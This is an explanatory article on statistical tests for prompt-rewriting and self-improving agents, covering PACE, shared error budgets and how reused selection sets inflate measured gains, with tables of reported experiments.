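The luck threshold for trading strategies compares a winner with everything the search has tried. An agent that rewrites its own prompt can also test each candidate against the current one and adopt it only if the evidence is strong. *PACE*, by the independent researcher ZayxShawn (2026), proposes a simple test of this kind. It describes greedy acceptance as an agent p-hacking itself, like a scientist who tries many analyses of the same data and reports only the statistically significant ones.

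### A bet on each task

PACE compares a candidate with the incumbent as follows:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run both prompts on the same task. If both succeed or both fail, discard the task.
3. Otherwise, bet half of the current wealth on the candidate. If only the candidate succeeded, wealth grows by half. If only the incumbent succeeded, wealth falls by half.
4. Promote the candidate as soon as wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, keep the incumbent.

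Using the same tasks for both prompts removes the luck of drawing easy ones. Statisticians call the tasks that remain after step 2 discordant.

Eight straight wins are enough for promotion, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. A candidate that loses once needs ten wins, because nine wins and one loss give only 19.2. A candidate always needs at least eight more wins than losses to pass.

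A useless candidate is equally likely to win or lose each discordant task, so every bet is fair and its average wealth stays at 1. Suppose we test many useless candidates, stopping each test when the candidate's wealth reaches 20 or the tasks run out. Their average final wealth is still 1. If more than 5% of them had reached 20, those alone would have pushed the average above 1, because wealth never falls below zero. So each useless candidate has at most a 5% chance of ever being promoted, a bound known as Ville's inequality. The bound holds whenever the test stops, because no stopping rule can raise the average wealth from fair bets. With an ordinary 5% test, an analyst who checks after every task and stops at the first significant result will promote more than 5% of useless candidates.

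The chance of promotion depends on the number of discordant tasks and on how many of them the candidate tends to win:

| Discordant tasks | Useless candidate (wins 50%) | Candidate that wins 60% | Candidate that wins 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 11% | 53% |
| 40 | 3.6% | 23% | 87% |

If 10 of 40 tasks are discordant, a candidate that wins 75% of them improves the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, yet PACE would miss it nine times in ten. Adding tasks helps this candidate much more than the one that wins 60%, because with bets of half the wealth, wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of discordant tasks. Betting a fifth of the wealth would be best for the 60% candidate, but promotion would then take at least 17 wins.

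### One real improvement, or none

ZayxShawn tested PACE on school mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Another language model proposed one prompt edit per round. The agent reused the same selection set of 40 problems in every round. ZayxShawn counted a promotion as false if accuracy did not rise on a separate audit set of 120 problems.

In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was one large, real improvement. ZayxShawn ran this experiment with five random seeds. The second experiment used three seeds and had no large improvement to find, and its scores were noisier because the models answered with some randomness.

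| Experiment | Model size | Greedy: promotions per run | Greedy: share false | Greedy: change in accuracy, points | PACE: promotions per run | PACE: change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planted improvement | 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | 1.0 | +57 |
| One planted improvement | 3 billion | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | 1.0 | +74 |
| No large improvement | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −5 | 0.3 | 0 |
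| No large improvement | 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3 | 0.3 | −1 |
| No large improvement | 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, PACE promoted the real improvement in every run and nothing else. It used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance, because it stopped each comparison once the evidence was strong enough. The 20-point advantage with the largest model is less certain, since greedy acceptance's results varied widely across the five seeds. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE in accuracy and false promotions, so these results are better evidence for paired testing than for betting.

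In the second experiment, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 promotions per run. The reported averages imply that PACE made two in total across the nine runs, and that both were false. Many of greedy acceptance's false promotions probably did no harm, since all of its promotions with the largest model were false and that model's accuracy did not change. The smallest model's accuracy, however, fell by 4.9 points. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in exploratory runs, but it did not recur in their pre-registered ones.

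The shares of edits labeled false are rough estimates because the audit set is small. If an edit changes the outcome on 10% of tasks, the measured change on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 2.9 points. ZayxShawn would then label an edit false nearly 30% of the time even if its true gain were 2 points. The difference in the number of promotions is the strongest evidence that greedy acceptance was promoting edits because of noise, since it does not depend on these labels. The same difference appeared on a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions.

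The planted improvement was also unusually easy to detect, since a gain of 57 points means about 11 more wins than losses even on 20 problems. PACE found it every time when ZayxShawn varied the selection set from 20 to 80 problems and the permitted error rate from 1% to 10%. ZayxShawn also planted a milder instruction, whose removal was worth about 18 points. On 40 problems, that is about seven more wins than losses, just short of the eight that PACE requires, and PACE gained only 14 points on average. Greedy acceptance gained all 18, though 17% of its promotions were false.

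### What the 5% covers

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so false promotions can still build up over many rounds. ZayxShawn tried a correction across rounds based on the false discovery rate, but left it out because it sometimes missed the planted improvement.

The limit, like the standard corrections for multiple testing, does not hold under adaptive reuse. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best-scoring of several candidates before the test also breaks it. The effect may be small in practice. Sun and colleagues applied an ordinary paired test at the 5% level to every candidate on a reused evaluation set. This led to four false promotions in 30 runs with 2,000 examples and three with 10,000, or about 2% and 1% of promotions, respectively.

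An agent that writes several candidates per round can test them together. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a whole batch with one incumbent and divides the permitted error among the candidates. Testing stops once the results predict, with a controlled chance of error, whether any candidate would meet the required gain on the full selection set. Stopping early saves evaluations, but the guarantee covers only scores on that set, so a candidate that suits its tasks by luck can still pass.

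ZayxShawn tested only prompt changes and one family of models. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) later ran PACE on two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. Their agents could also change how they used memory and organized their work. The researchers ran each model for 30 rounds with five seeds on each of three benchmarks, two of reading comprehension and one of programming.

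Between 35% and 65% of greedy acceptance's promotions were false, depending on the model and benchmark. PACE made no false promotions in five of the six model-benchmark combinations, and 7% of its promotions were false in the sixth. But it accepted only 4% to 16% of the candidates that were real improvements, compared with 38% to 60% for greedy acceptance. Its average final gain was still 22.4 points, against 23.6 for greedy acceptance, so many of the improvements it missed must have been small or have overlapped with others. Hu and Tang likewise found that the acceptance rules they tested did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

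### One error budget for a whole run

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit the chance of even one false promotion in a run, which is the family-wise standard. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and set a single error budget for the whole run, such as 5%.

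One of their schedules gives the k-th test a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) of the 5% budget, so the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These amounts never add up to more than 5%, however many tests the agent runs. The chance of at least one false promotion is at most the sum of the chances for each test, so it also stays below 5%. Each test uses up its share even if the candidate fails. The guarantee holds only if each test remains valid after the agent has chosen its candidate, for example because it uses new data.

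Later candidates therefore face a much harder test. With PACE's bets, the tenth candidate would have to reach a wealth of 2,200, which takes 19 straight wins. On a selection set of 40 tasks, that candidate would need a lead of at least 48 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues measured this drawback in simulations of four settings, each with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. When every test used the full 5%, between 3.4% and 4.0% of runs contained a false promotion. The shared budget cut this to at most 0.2%, but the agents ended with lower performance and used more evaluations in all four settings. Nearly all of the reduction came from blocking changes that had no effect rather than harmful ones.

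The simulated tests were weak partly because of their betting rule. A candidate that wins 55% of comparisons had a 29% chance of passing within 512 comparisons at the 5% level, and under a 5% chance at the stricter level used for the tenth test. Wu and colleagues calculate that even the best possible test would pass it less than 15% of the time at that stricter level. A better betting rule could therefore recover some of the lost improvements, but most would still fail because the error allowance is so small.

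They also used the method to train an image classifier. The first candidate, trained at a lower learning rate, beat the incumbent on 3,941 of 25,000 test draws, lost on 954, and easily passed. It scored 77.4% on held-out images, against 65.4% for the original. The second candidate won 401 draws and lost 405, and the method rejected it. A separate 5% test for each candidate would have made the same two decisions, so this short run shows no benefit from sharing the budget.

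Gao and colleagues also tested two versions of the statistical Gödel machine. One never accepted a change, and the other accepted three in total across its 30 runs. Their own method, TRUST, uses a more lenient standard related to the false discovery rate. They set it to keep the expected share of promotions that lose 10 or more points at or below 30%. On average, 2.8% of its promotions failed to improve performance, and its final gain was 24.8 points, slightly more than with greedy acceptance. When tasks are reused, its guarantee depends on a correction that the user has to choose, and Gao and colleagues do not say how to find the right value.

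*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds the statistical Gödel machine's shared error budget into a larger agent. After each round, the agent records a certificate showing its decision and how much of the budget it used. Its test for scaffold changes also accounts for the possibility that a change alters the data later used to judge the agent. Sengupta does not prove that this combination keeps false promotions within the budget.

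In the only run that used this test alone, on 52 software bugs, the agent accepted no changes to its scaffold. It fixed 36 bugs, compared with 29 in a control run with all the self-improvement methods switched off. Sengupta attributes this difference of seven to chance, since the scaffold had not changed. The full system, which left this test out to save time, fixed 34 bugs in its single run with the same model. Its reported gain of five over the control is therefore smaller than the difference Sengupta attributes to chance.

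## How far prompt-rewriting loops overstate their gains

PACE and the shared error budgets limit how often an agent makes a false promotion. Developers also need to know how much of the rise in the agent's score is real. In October 2026, Hu and Tang measured this in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions.

### A model of one round

In each round, the proposer writes K rewrites of the incumbent, and the system scores them all on the same n tasks. A candidate's measured gain is its score minus the incumbent's. Hu and Tang's model divides it into three parts:

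measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error

True gains vary around a mean μ with a standard deviation s, and μ is negative if the typical rewrite does harm. All candidates in the round share one error, with standard deviation c, because the loop compares them with the same incumbent on the same tasks. Each candidate also has its own error, with standard deviation e. The model assumes that the true gains and both errors are normal and independent.

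The expected overstatement of the best candidate's gain follows in four steps:

1. The shared error moves all the candidates up or down together, so it does not affect which one wins. They differ only in true gain plus own error, which has a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).
2. The best of K candidates should therefore lead the average one by m × √(s² + e²), where m is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. For four candidates, m is 1.03.
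3. On average, a share s²/(s² + e²) of this lead is real, as in Smith and Winkler's correction. The remaining share, e²/(s² + e²), is luck.
4. The expected overstatement is the lead times luck's share, or m × e²/√(s² + e²). On fresh tasks the shared error averages zero and adds nothing.

In pilot runs with a small model on question classification, true gains after the first round averaged −9.4 points, with a standard deviation of 7.1. Suppose c and e are both 5.6 points, which is realistic for 16 tasks. The best of four candidates should then lead the average one by 9.3 points, of which 5.7 are real and 3.6 are luck. Its measured gain should be about −0.1 points and its true gain −3.7. With 256 tasks, e would be 1.4 points, and the overstatement would fall from 3.6 points to 0.3.

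Greedy acceptance increases the overstatement because errors in a candidate's favor help it pass. In the 16-task example, it would promote a candidate in 49% of rounds. The promoted candidates would show an average gain of 6.8 points, but their true average change would be a loss of 1.3 points.

The best rule for a single round is to estimate each candidate's true gain from the scores and promote the highest only if the estimate is above zero. The estimate is:

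μ + s²/(s² + e²) × (candidate's measured gain − round average) + s²/(s² + e² + Kc²) × (round average − μ)

Without shared error, this would amount to a fixed threshold of −μ × e²/s² on the measured gain, with e² now covering all the error. In the example, the threshold would be 11.7 points with 16 tasks but only 0.7 with 256. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is right only if the average effect of a rewrite is zero.

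With shared error, the threshold also depends on the average measured gain of the round's four candidates. If that average is −9.4 points, as expected, the best candidate needs a measured gain of 5.8 points. If the average is zero, it needs 11.5, because a higher average than expected suggests that the incumbent was unlucky on these tasks.

### Most rewrites did harm

Hu and Tang mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each model began with a one-sentence instruction and wrote four rewrites per round, usually for 20 rounds. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school math problems (GSM8K). In some runs the researchers scored every rewrite, including the rejected ones, on 600 held-out examples.

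On TREC, between 75% and 100% of first-round rewrites improved on the original sentence. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the prompt they would replace, depending on the model and task, and on average they lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Stronger proposers did little better. Some of the apparent improvements were probably luck, since even with 600 tasks a measured gain has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points.

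Luck accounted for about as much of the winner's lead over the other candidates as predicted. With 16 tasks, between 1% and 51% of the lead was real. The predicted and observed shares differed by an average of 6 percentage points across nine combinations of model, task and software, with 8 to 256 tasks.

For first-round promotions in ordinary loops with 16 tasks, the model also predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, close to the observed 9.1. It was much less accurate for individual settings. On Banking77, for example, it predicted 7.0 points, but the observed figure was 12.9, though from only four promotions.

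### The pre-registered runs

Hu and Tang then wrote five hypotheses in a dated plan and tested them with new random seeds and new held-out tasks. The proposer now received failures from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. Each cell in the table is the average of eight greedy runs, in percentage points. Inflation is measured at the end of the run.

| Model and task | Inflation, 16 tasks | Inflation, 256 tasks | True gain, 16 tasks | True gain, 256 tasks |
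|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The hypothesis that larger selection sets reduce inflation had the strongest support. Final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was significant in three settings but not quite on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

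The hypothesis that larger sets also produce better instructions held on TREC but not on GSM8K, where the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2. More precise scoring can help only if the proposer writes a better instruction to select.

Hu and Tang also expected greedy acceptance with 16 tasks to lower true accuracy on Banking77, because exploratory runs had lost 5.4 points there. The new runs lost only 0.6 points (standard error 0.7), and accuracy fell in four of the eight seeds. The selection-set score rose by 12.5 points in the same runs, so the loop appeared to be improving while its true accuracy hardly changed.

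Hu and Tang did not replicate the 4.9-point loss from the PACE experiments, though ZayxShawn had seen it in a smaller model. With three seeds and a standard deviation of 3.0 points, that loss has a p-value of about 0.1, so it is weak evidence that the useless promotions made under greedy acceptance cause cumulative harm.

The last two hypotheses were that stricter acceptance rules would beat greedy acceptance, and both failed.

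### Stricter rules did not produce better agents

One of these rules, a calibrated gate, applies the Bayesian estimate above with μ and s taken from a pilot run. The other, select-then-confirm, picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and promotes it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. Hu and Tang also ran an ordinary paired test at the 5% level. The table combines the four settings, with 32 runs per rule and set size. A promotion counts as harmful if held-out accuracy fell.

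| Rule | Promotions, 16 tasks | Harmful | Average true gain | Promotions, 64 tasks | Harmful | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 69 | 28% | 7.1 | 111 | 31% | 9.3 |
| Calibrated gate | 50 | 30% | 5.0 | 82 | 30% | 8.1 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 16% | 5.5 | 60 | 27% | 8.6 |
| Paired test at 5% | 3 | 0% | 2.0 | 28 | 18% | 7.7 |

With 16 tasks, the calibrated gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). Neither pooled difference is significant, but the gate's interval includes improvements of at most 0.1 points. The gate did worst on GSM8K, where its calibration came from a single exploratory run. Hu and Tang also found later that they had subtracted too much noise when estimating s in the pilot, so a better-calibrated gate might do somewhat better.

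With 16 tasks, the paired test promoted no harmful rewrites, but it produced the worst agents. A candidate needs at least five more wins than losses to pass, which is a lead of 31 points. Few rewrites are that good, so most runs kept their original sentence and missed the large improvements available on TREC.

The calibrated gate did better when Hu and Tang replayed single decisions on fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and the average gate decision was 0.77 points better than the greedy one. This was mainly because the gate promoted less often, in 8% of decisions instead of 44%, and more than half of its promotions were still harmful. With 128 tasks, the gate's advantage shrank to 0.08 points, which chance could explain.

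These replays draw new tasks for every decision, while whole runs reuse them. Hu and Tang suggest that this reuse causes lock-in. A prompt that scored well by luck keeps its high score on the selection set, and later candidates must beat that score to replace it. Greedy acceptance then already has a hidden threshold, and a stricter rule adds another.

For example, suppose an incumbent with a true success rate of 60% got 12 of 16 tasks right by luck. A candidate with a true rate of 70% would have only a 25% chance of scoring higher, if its luck were independent of the incumbent's. If the incumbent had got 10 right, that chance would be 66%. In practice, a rewrite may inherit some of the incumbent's luck, which would weaken the effect.

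Two results fit this explanation. With 16 tasks, the incumbent's inflation, measured relative to the starting instruction, rose from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 after the tenth. Promotions against an incumbent that had itself won on the same tasks overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 predicted by the model for fresh tasks. This smaller overstatement would be expected if part of a new candidate's luck only offsets the incumbent's.

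In one small experiment, Hu and Tang drew a new selection set of 64 tasks every round, which should prevent lock-in. The loop made 33 promotions, compared with 16 when it reused tasks, and 39% of them were harmful, compared with 25%. The final gain was 14.4 points with fresh tasks and 21.3 with reused ones, so reuse may have prevented some bad changes. But the experiment had only three seeds in one setting, the proposer produced fewer valid candidates with fresh tasks, and the difference in harmful shares was not significant.

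It is also unclear whether lock-in blocks useful changes. In runs where every candidate was scored on held-out tasks, 16% of candidates after the tenth round had a positive held-out gain, but only 1.7% beat the incumbent on the selection set. Most of those held-out gains were below 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Hu and Tang did not isolate lock-in experimentally, so it remains a plausible but undemonstrated cause of the whole-run results.

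### GEPA and MIPROv2

The same overstatement appears in software that developers use to improve prompts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name that keeps a pool of prompts instead of one incumbent. The method picks a prompt that does best on at least one validation task, and a language model rewrites it after reading a few attempts at training tasks. If the new version does better on those tasks, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool. It finally returns the prompt with the highest average validation score, so the validation set serves as the selection set.

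MIPROv2 is a version of the method in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024). It writes its candidate instructions at the start, then uses Bayesian optimization to predict from earlier scores which candidates are worth trying next.

Hu and Tang ran both optimizers on Qwen3.5-4B, with a larger model writing the prompts. The table compares the gain in validation score with the true gain on 600 held-out tasks. Gains are in points, averaged over five seeds. The strong starts are prompts from earlier GEPA runs.

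| Optimizer and task | Validation gain, 16 tasks | True gain | Validation gain, 256 tasks | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA, TREC, strong start | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77, strong start | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
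| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation tasks, about half of GEPA's apparent gain on TREC was real, and almost none was real when GEPA started from a good prompt. Similarly, when Qwen3.5-4B used the simple loop to refine a competent instruction of its own on TREC, its score on 16 tasks rose by 14.8 points across eight seeds, while its held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

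A larger validation set made GEPA's scores more accurate but did not produce much better prompts. The number of evaluations was fixed, so a smaller set let GEPA try more candidates, which made up for the less accurate scores. After 2,250 evaluations, GEPA had 91 prompts in its pool with 16 validation tasks and 9 with 256. The true gains on TREC were 18.5 points with 16 tasks and 19.0 with 256.

MIPROv2 tried nearly the same instructions with either validation set, so its results show the benefit of better measurement more directly. On TREC, using 256 tasks instead of 16 roughly doubled the true gain but required 16 times as much evaluation. With 16 tasks, several instructions sometimes tied for the highest score, and MIPROv2 returned the first.

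These results do not show that GEPA's published gains are inflated, because Agrawal and colleagues measured those gains on separate test sets, and several of their experiments used 300 validation tasks. But small validation sets are normal in practice. The GEPA project's website recommends 30 to 300 examples in total, split evenly when there are fewer than 200, which can leave as few as 15 for validation. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest smaller validation sets as a way to save evaluations. Hu and Tang's results suggest that small validation sets need not harm the prompt, but that the validation score should not be treated as a measure of its quality.

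### Larger models and longer tasks

Hu and Tang did not test multi-step agents. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA on a GPT-5.4 agent that searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. Language models helped score the reports from 0 to 1. In a run with 24 validation tasks, the validation score rose by 0.202, but the score on 500 held-out tasks rose by only 0.079. In two more runs, the validation scores rose by 0.290 and 0.147, and the held-out scores by 0.130 and 0.112 respectively. Across the three runs, the average held-out gain was about half the average validation gain.

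Answers copied from training tasks made up nearly half of the winning prompt in the first run, but they could hardly have raised the validation score, because the validation tasks covered different topics. The prompt gained only 0.090 even on the training tasks. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selecting prompts on few tasks with noisy scoring, and the numbers are consistent with this. Judging by the variation on held-out tasks, a gain measured on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065, so the highest-scoring of six independent rewrites with no real effect would appear to gain about 0.08.

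Scoring every answer three times did not help. In a separate comparison with two runs per method, the held-out gain was 0.059 with repeated scoring and 0.075 without it. Repeated scoring averages out some of the scoring noise, but not the chance variation from which 24 tasks are in the set.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, compared selection-set gains with the gains expected from luck alone. For each run, they took the task-by-task differences between the winner and the starting prompt, subtracted their average, and randomly flipped the signs to simulate candidates that were no better on average than the starting prompt. They simulated as many candidates as the run had scored and recorded the best one's gain. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash on questions that require combining several paragraphs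 (HotpotQA) and on harder mathematics (MATH-500). SkillOpt, the greedy method for editing a document of advice, used the same model.

| Method and task | Candidates | Selection-set gain, points | Median gain from luck | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

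SkillOpt and GEPA both gained 6 points on MATH-500. Luck alone would often produce a gain that large in the best of SkillOpt's 20 candidates, but rarely in the best of GEPA's three, and only GEPA's gain carried over to new tasks. Comparing a gain with what luck would produce from the same number of candidates is deflation applied to prompts, and in these four cases it separated the real gain from the others.

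The check would probably have failed on another model, Qwen3.8-27B. With that model, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on its HotpotQA selection set but lost 3.2 on new tasks. Luck of the size shown in the table would rarely produce such a gain, though Giummarra and colleagues did not repeat the simulation for this model. SkillOpt's results on new tasks also include the effect of adding any skill document to the prompt, so bad selection may not explain the whole reversal.

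### Checking the gain on 64 unused tasks

A developer can measure a loop's true gain without changing how it promotes candidates. Hu and Tang propose scoring the starting instruction and the current one on tasks the loop has never used for selection. They tested this audit on 151 runs with 16 selection tasks and an average true gain of 6.2 points. In the table, "typical error" means the root mean square error, in points.

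| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in selection-set score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The same, shrunk using the loop's own records | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 16 unused tasks | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 64 unused tasks | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit on 128 unused tasks | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage needs no extra evaluations, only the task-by-task scores that a trial ledger would contain. It nearly removes the average bias over all runs, but the bias still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings under greedy acceptance. Shrinkage compares candidates within a round, so it cannot detect luck they all share on a reused selection set.

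The audit on 64 tasks removes the average bias and takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop uses to score candidates. A single audit is still off by about 6 points, nearly as much as the average true gain, so it can expose a false gain of 20 points but cannot confirm a real gain of 3. Halving the error would take about four times as many tasks. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also uses held-out data to correct the results reported after such a search.

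Using 256 selection tasks instead of 16 reduces the typical error of the loop's own score to 4.7 points, but a 20-round run then needs 20,480 evaluations. A run with 16 selection tasks and one audit on 64 tasks needs 1,408 evaluations. The audit makes the reported gain more accurate but does not improve the agent, and it stays unbiased only if the developer does not use its results to choose between versions.

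## Research agents that reused a validation set with little overfitting

Hu and Tang's prompt loops scored every candidate on the same 16 tasks and ended with scores 13 to 20 points too high. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found hardly any score inflation in agents that develop machine learning models, although some of these agents reused one validation set (the usual machine learning term for a selection set) for several hundred rounds. Their validation sets held at least 5,000 examples, which explains part of the difference. Bertran, Roth and Wu also propose that the agents overfit little because winning strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words.

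### Warnings from theory

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) began the systematic study of adaptive reuse in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. If an analyst fixes all the candidates in advance, the amount of data needed to score them accurately grows only with the logarithm of their number. If the analyst sees exact scores and uses them to design later candidates, the amount needed can grow in proportion to their number. They cited Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, as clear evidence of the problem, because scores on reused test sets there often exceeded scores on data used only once.

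A simulation in Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, shows how reusing a held-out set can lead to overfitting. The held-out set contained 10,000 examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random yes-or-no label. The analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training data and the held-out set, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, though no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

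Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out set:

1. Compare the candidate's score on the training data with its score on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, report the training score. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. Otherwise, report the held-out score with some random noise added, and use up one unit of a fixed budget.
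4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. The noise limits how much any single example can affect the answers, so the analyst cannot gradually learn the quirks of the held-out set. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduced a simpler method for competition leaderboards. The method releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. After k submissions scored on n examples, an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow like √(k/n), while the Ladder's worst-case error grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n. To show the danger of releasing full scores, Blum and Hardt submitted random guesses and combined the better ones by vote, much like candidate 101 in the earlier coin-toss example.

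They also point out that analysts who check only whether a submission is well above their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder. If the proposer learns nothing else from the selection set, greedy acceptance comes close to this, although it requires no margin. Many loops reveal much more to the proposer. *MAGNET* (2026), for example, uses the same evaluation set to analyze errors, choose models and decide when to stop, and warns that this risks overfitting.

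### Old benchmarks and new test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image classification benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. Models scored 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images rather than overfitting, because the ranking of the models hardly changed and each extra point on the old test set corresponded to 1.69 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. If later models had owed their lead to luck on the old images, that lead would have shrunk.

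Kaggle competitions avoid this complication. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, which provides scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winners. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, some of which had tens of thousands of submissions. Even among the top submissions, where overfitting should be worst, its effect was typically below one percentage point. This contradicts the evidence that Dwork and colleagues drew from Kaggle.

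Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps. One had split its data badly, one drew all its data from seven people, and three had only 90 to 209 examples in the public or private part. Roelofs and colleagues doubt that adaptive reuse caused these gaps, partly because the gaps narrowed among the very best submissions. They still suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set, far more than most prompt loops use.

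### How a short description limits luck

Suppose that everything an agent learns from the validation set must pass through one message, chosen from a list of M possible messages that does not depend on the validation data. The bound on overfitting then follows in four steps:

1. Each message leads to one model, which a second agent can build without seeing the validation set.
2. For any one of these models, the chance that its score on n validation examples differs from its true performance by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality.
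3. The chance that this happens to at least one of the M models is at most M times as large.
4. Setting that total equal to δ and solving for ε gives a margin that covers all M models at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

The bound holds even when the agent reuses the validation set adaptively, because its final message must be one of the M possible messages regardless of how it searched. A message of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so with n validation examples the margin grows roughly like √(k/n). A short message therefore limits overfitting only if the validation set is large relative to the message's length.

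Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, applied this idea to published image classifiers. They estimated how many bits it would take to describe a model to an expert who knew everything discovered before the test set existed and nothing discovered since. Their estimate for ResNet-152 was 426 bits. With 50,000 images, this implies with 95% confidence that the model's true error rate is below 7.39%. Its measured error rate was 4.49%.

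Another explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that the models people submit tend to make the same mistakes. When models are similar, there are fewer chances for one to score well by luck, as with overlapping trading rules. Both explanations could be true.

### Short prompts and one-bit feedback

Bertran and colleagues tested the short-description idea on eight tasks, including image classification, language modeling and predicting incomes from census data. An agent called the explorer repeatedly edited training code, trained a model and received its validation score. A second agent compressed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). The prompt typically named a type of model and a few settings. A third agent, the reproducer, received only this prompt, the training data and some starter code.

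The researchers did this each time an explorer reached a new best score. With 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. The explorers' scores on held-out data also stayed close to their validation scores throughout.

However, the 5% criterion is lenient. An empty prompt would have passed in sentiment classification, where reproducers given one reached 91.1% accuracy and the best model in a related experiment reached 94.3%. The same is true of the census task (79.2% against 81.9%). A language modeling test gives better evidence. The explorer had made about 30 non-default choices, and reproducers matched its held-out performance with as few as 16 tokens but did much worse with 8.

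The formal guarantee for these prompts is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the margin for a 32-token prompt is about 20 percentage points on 5,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

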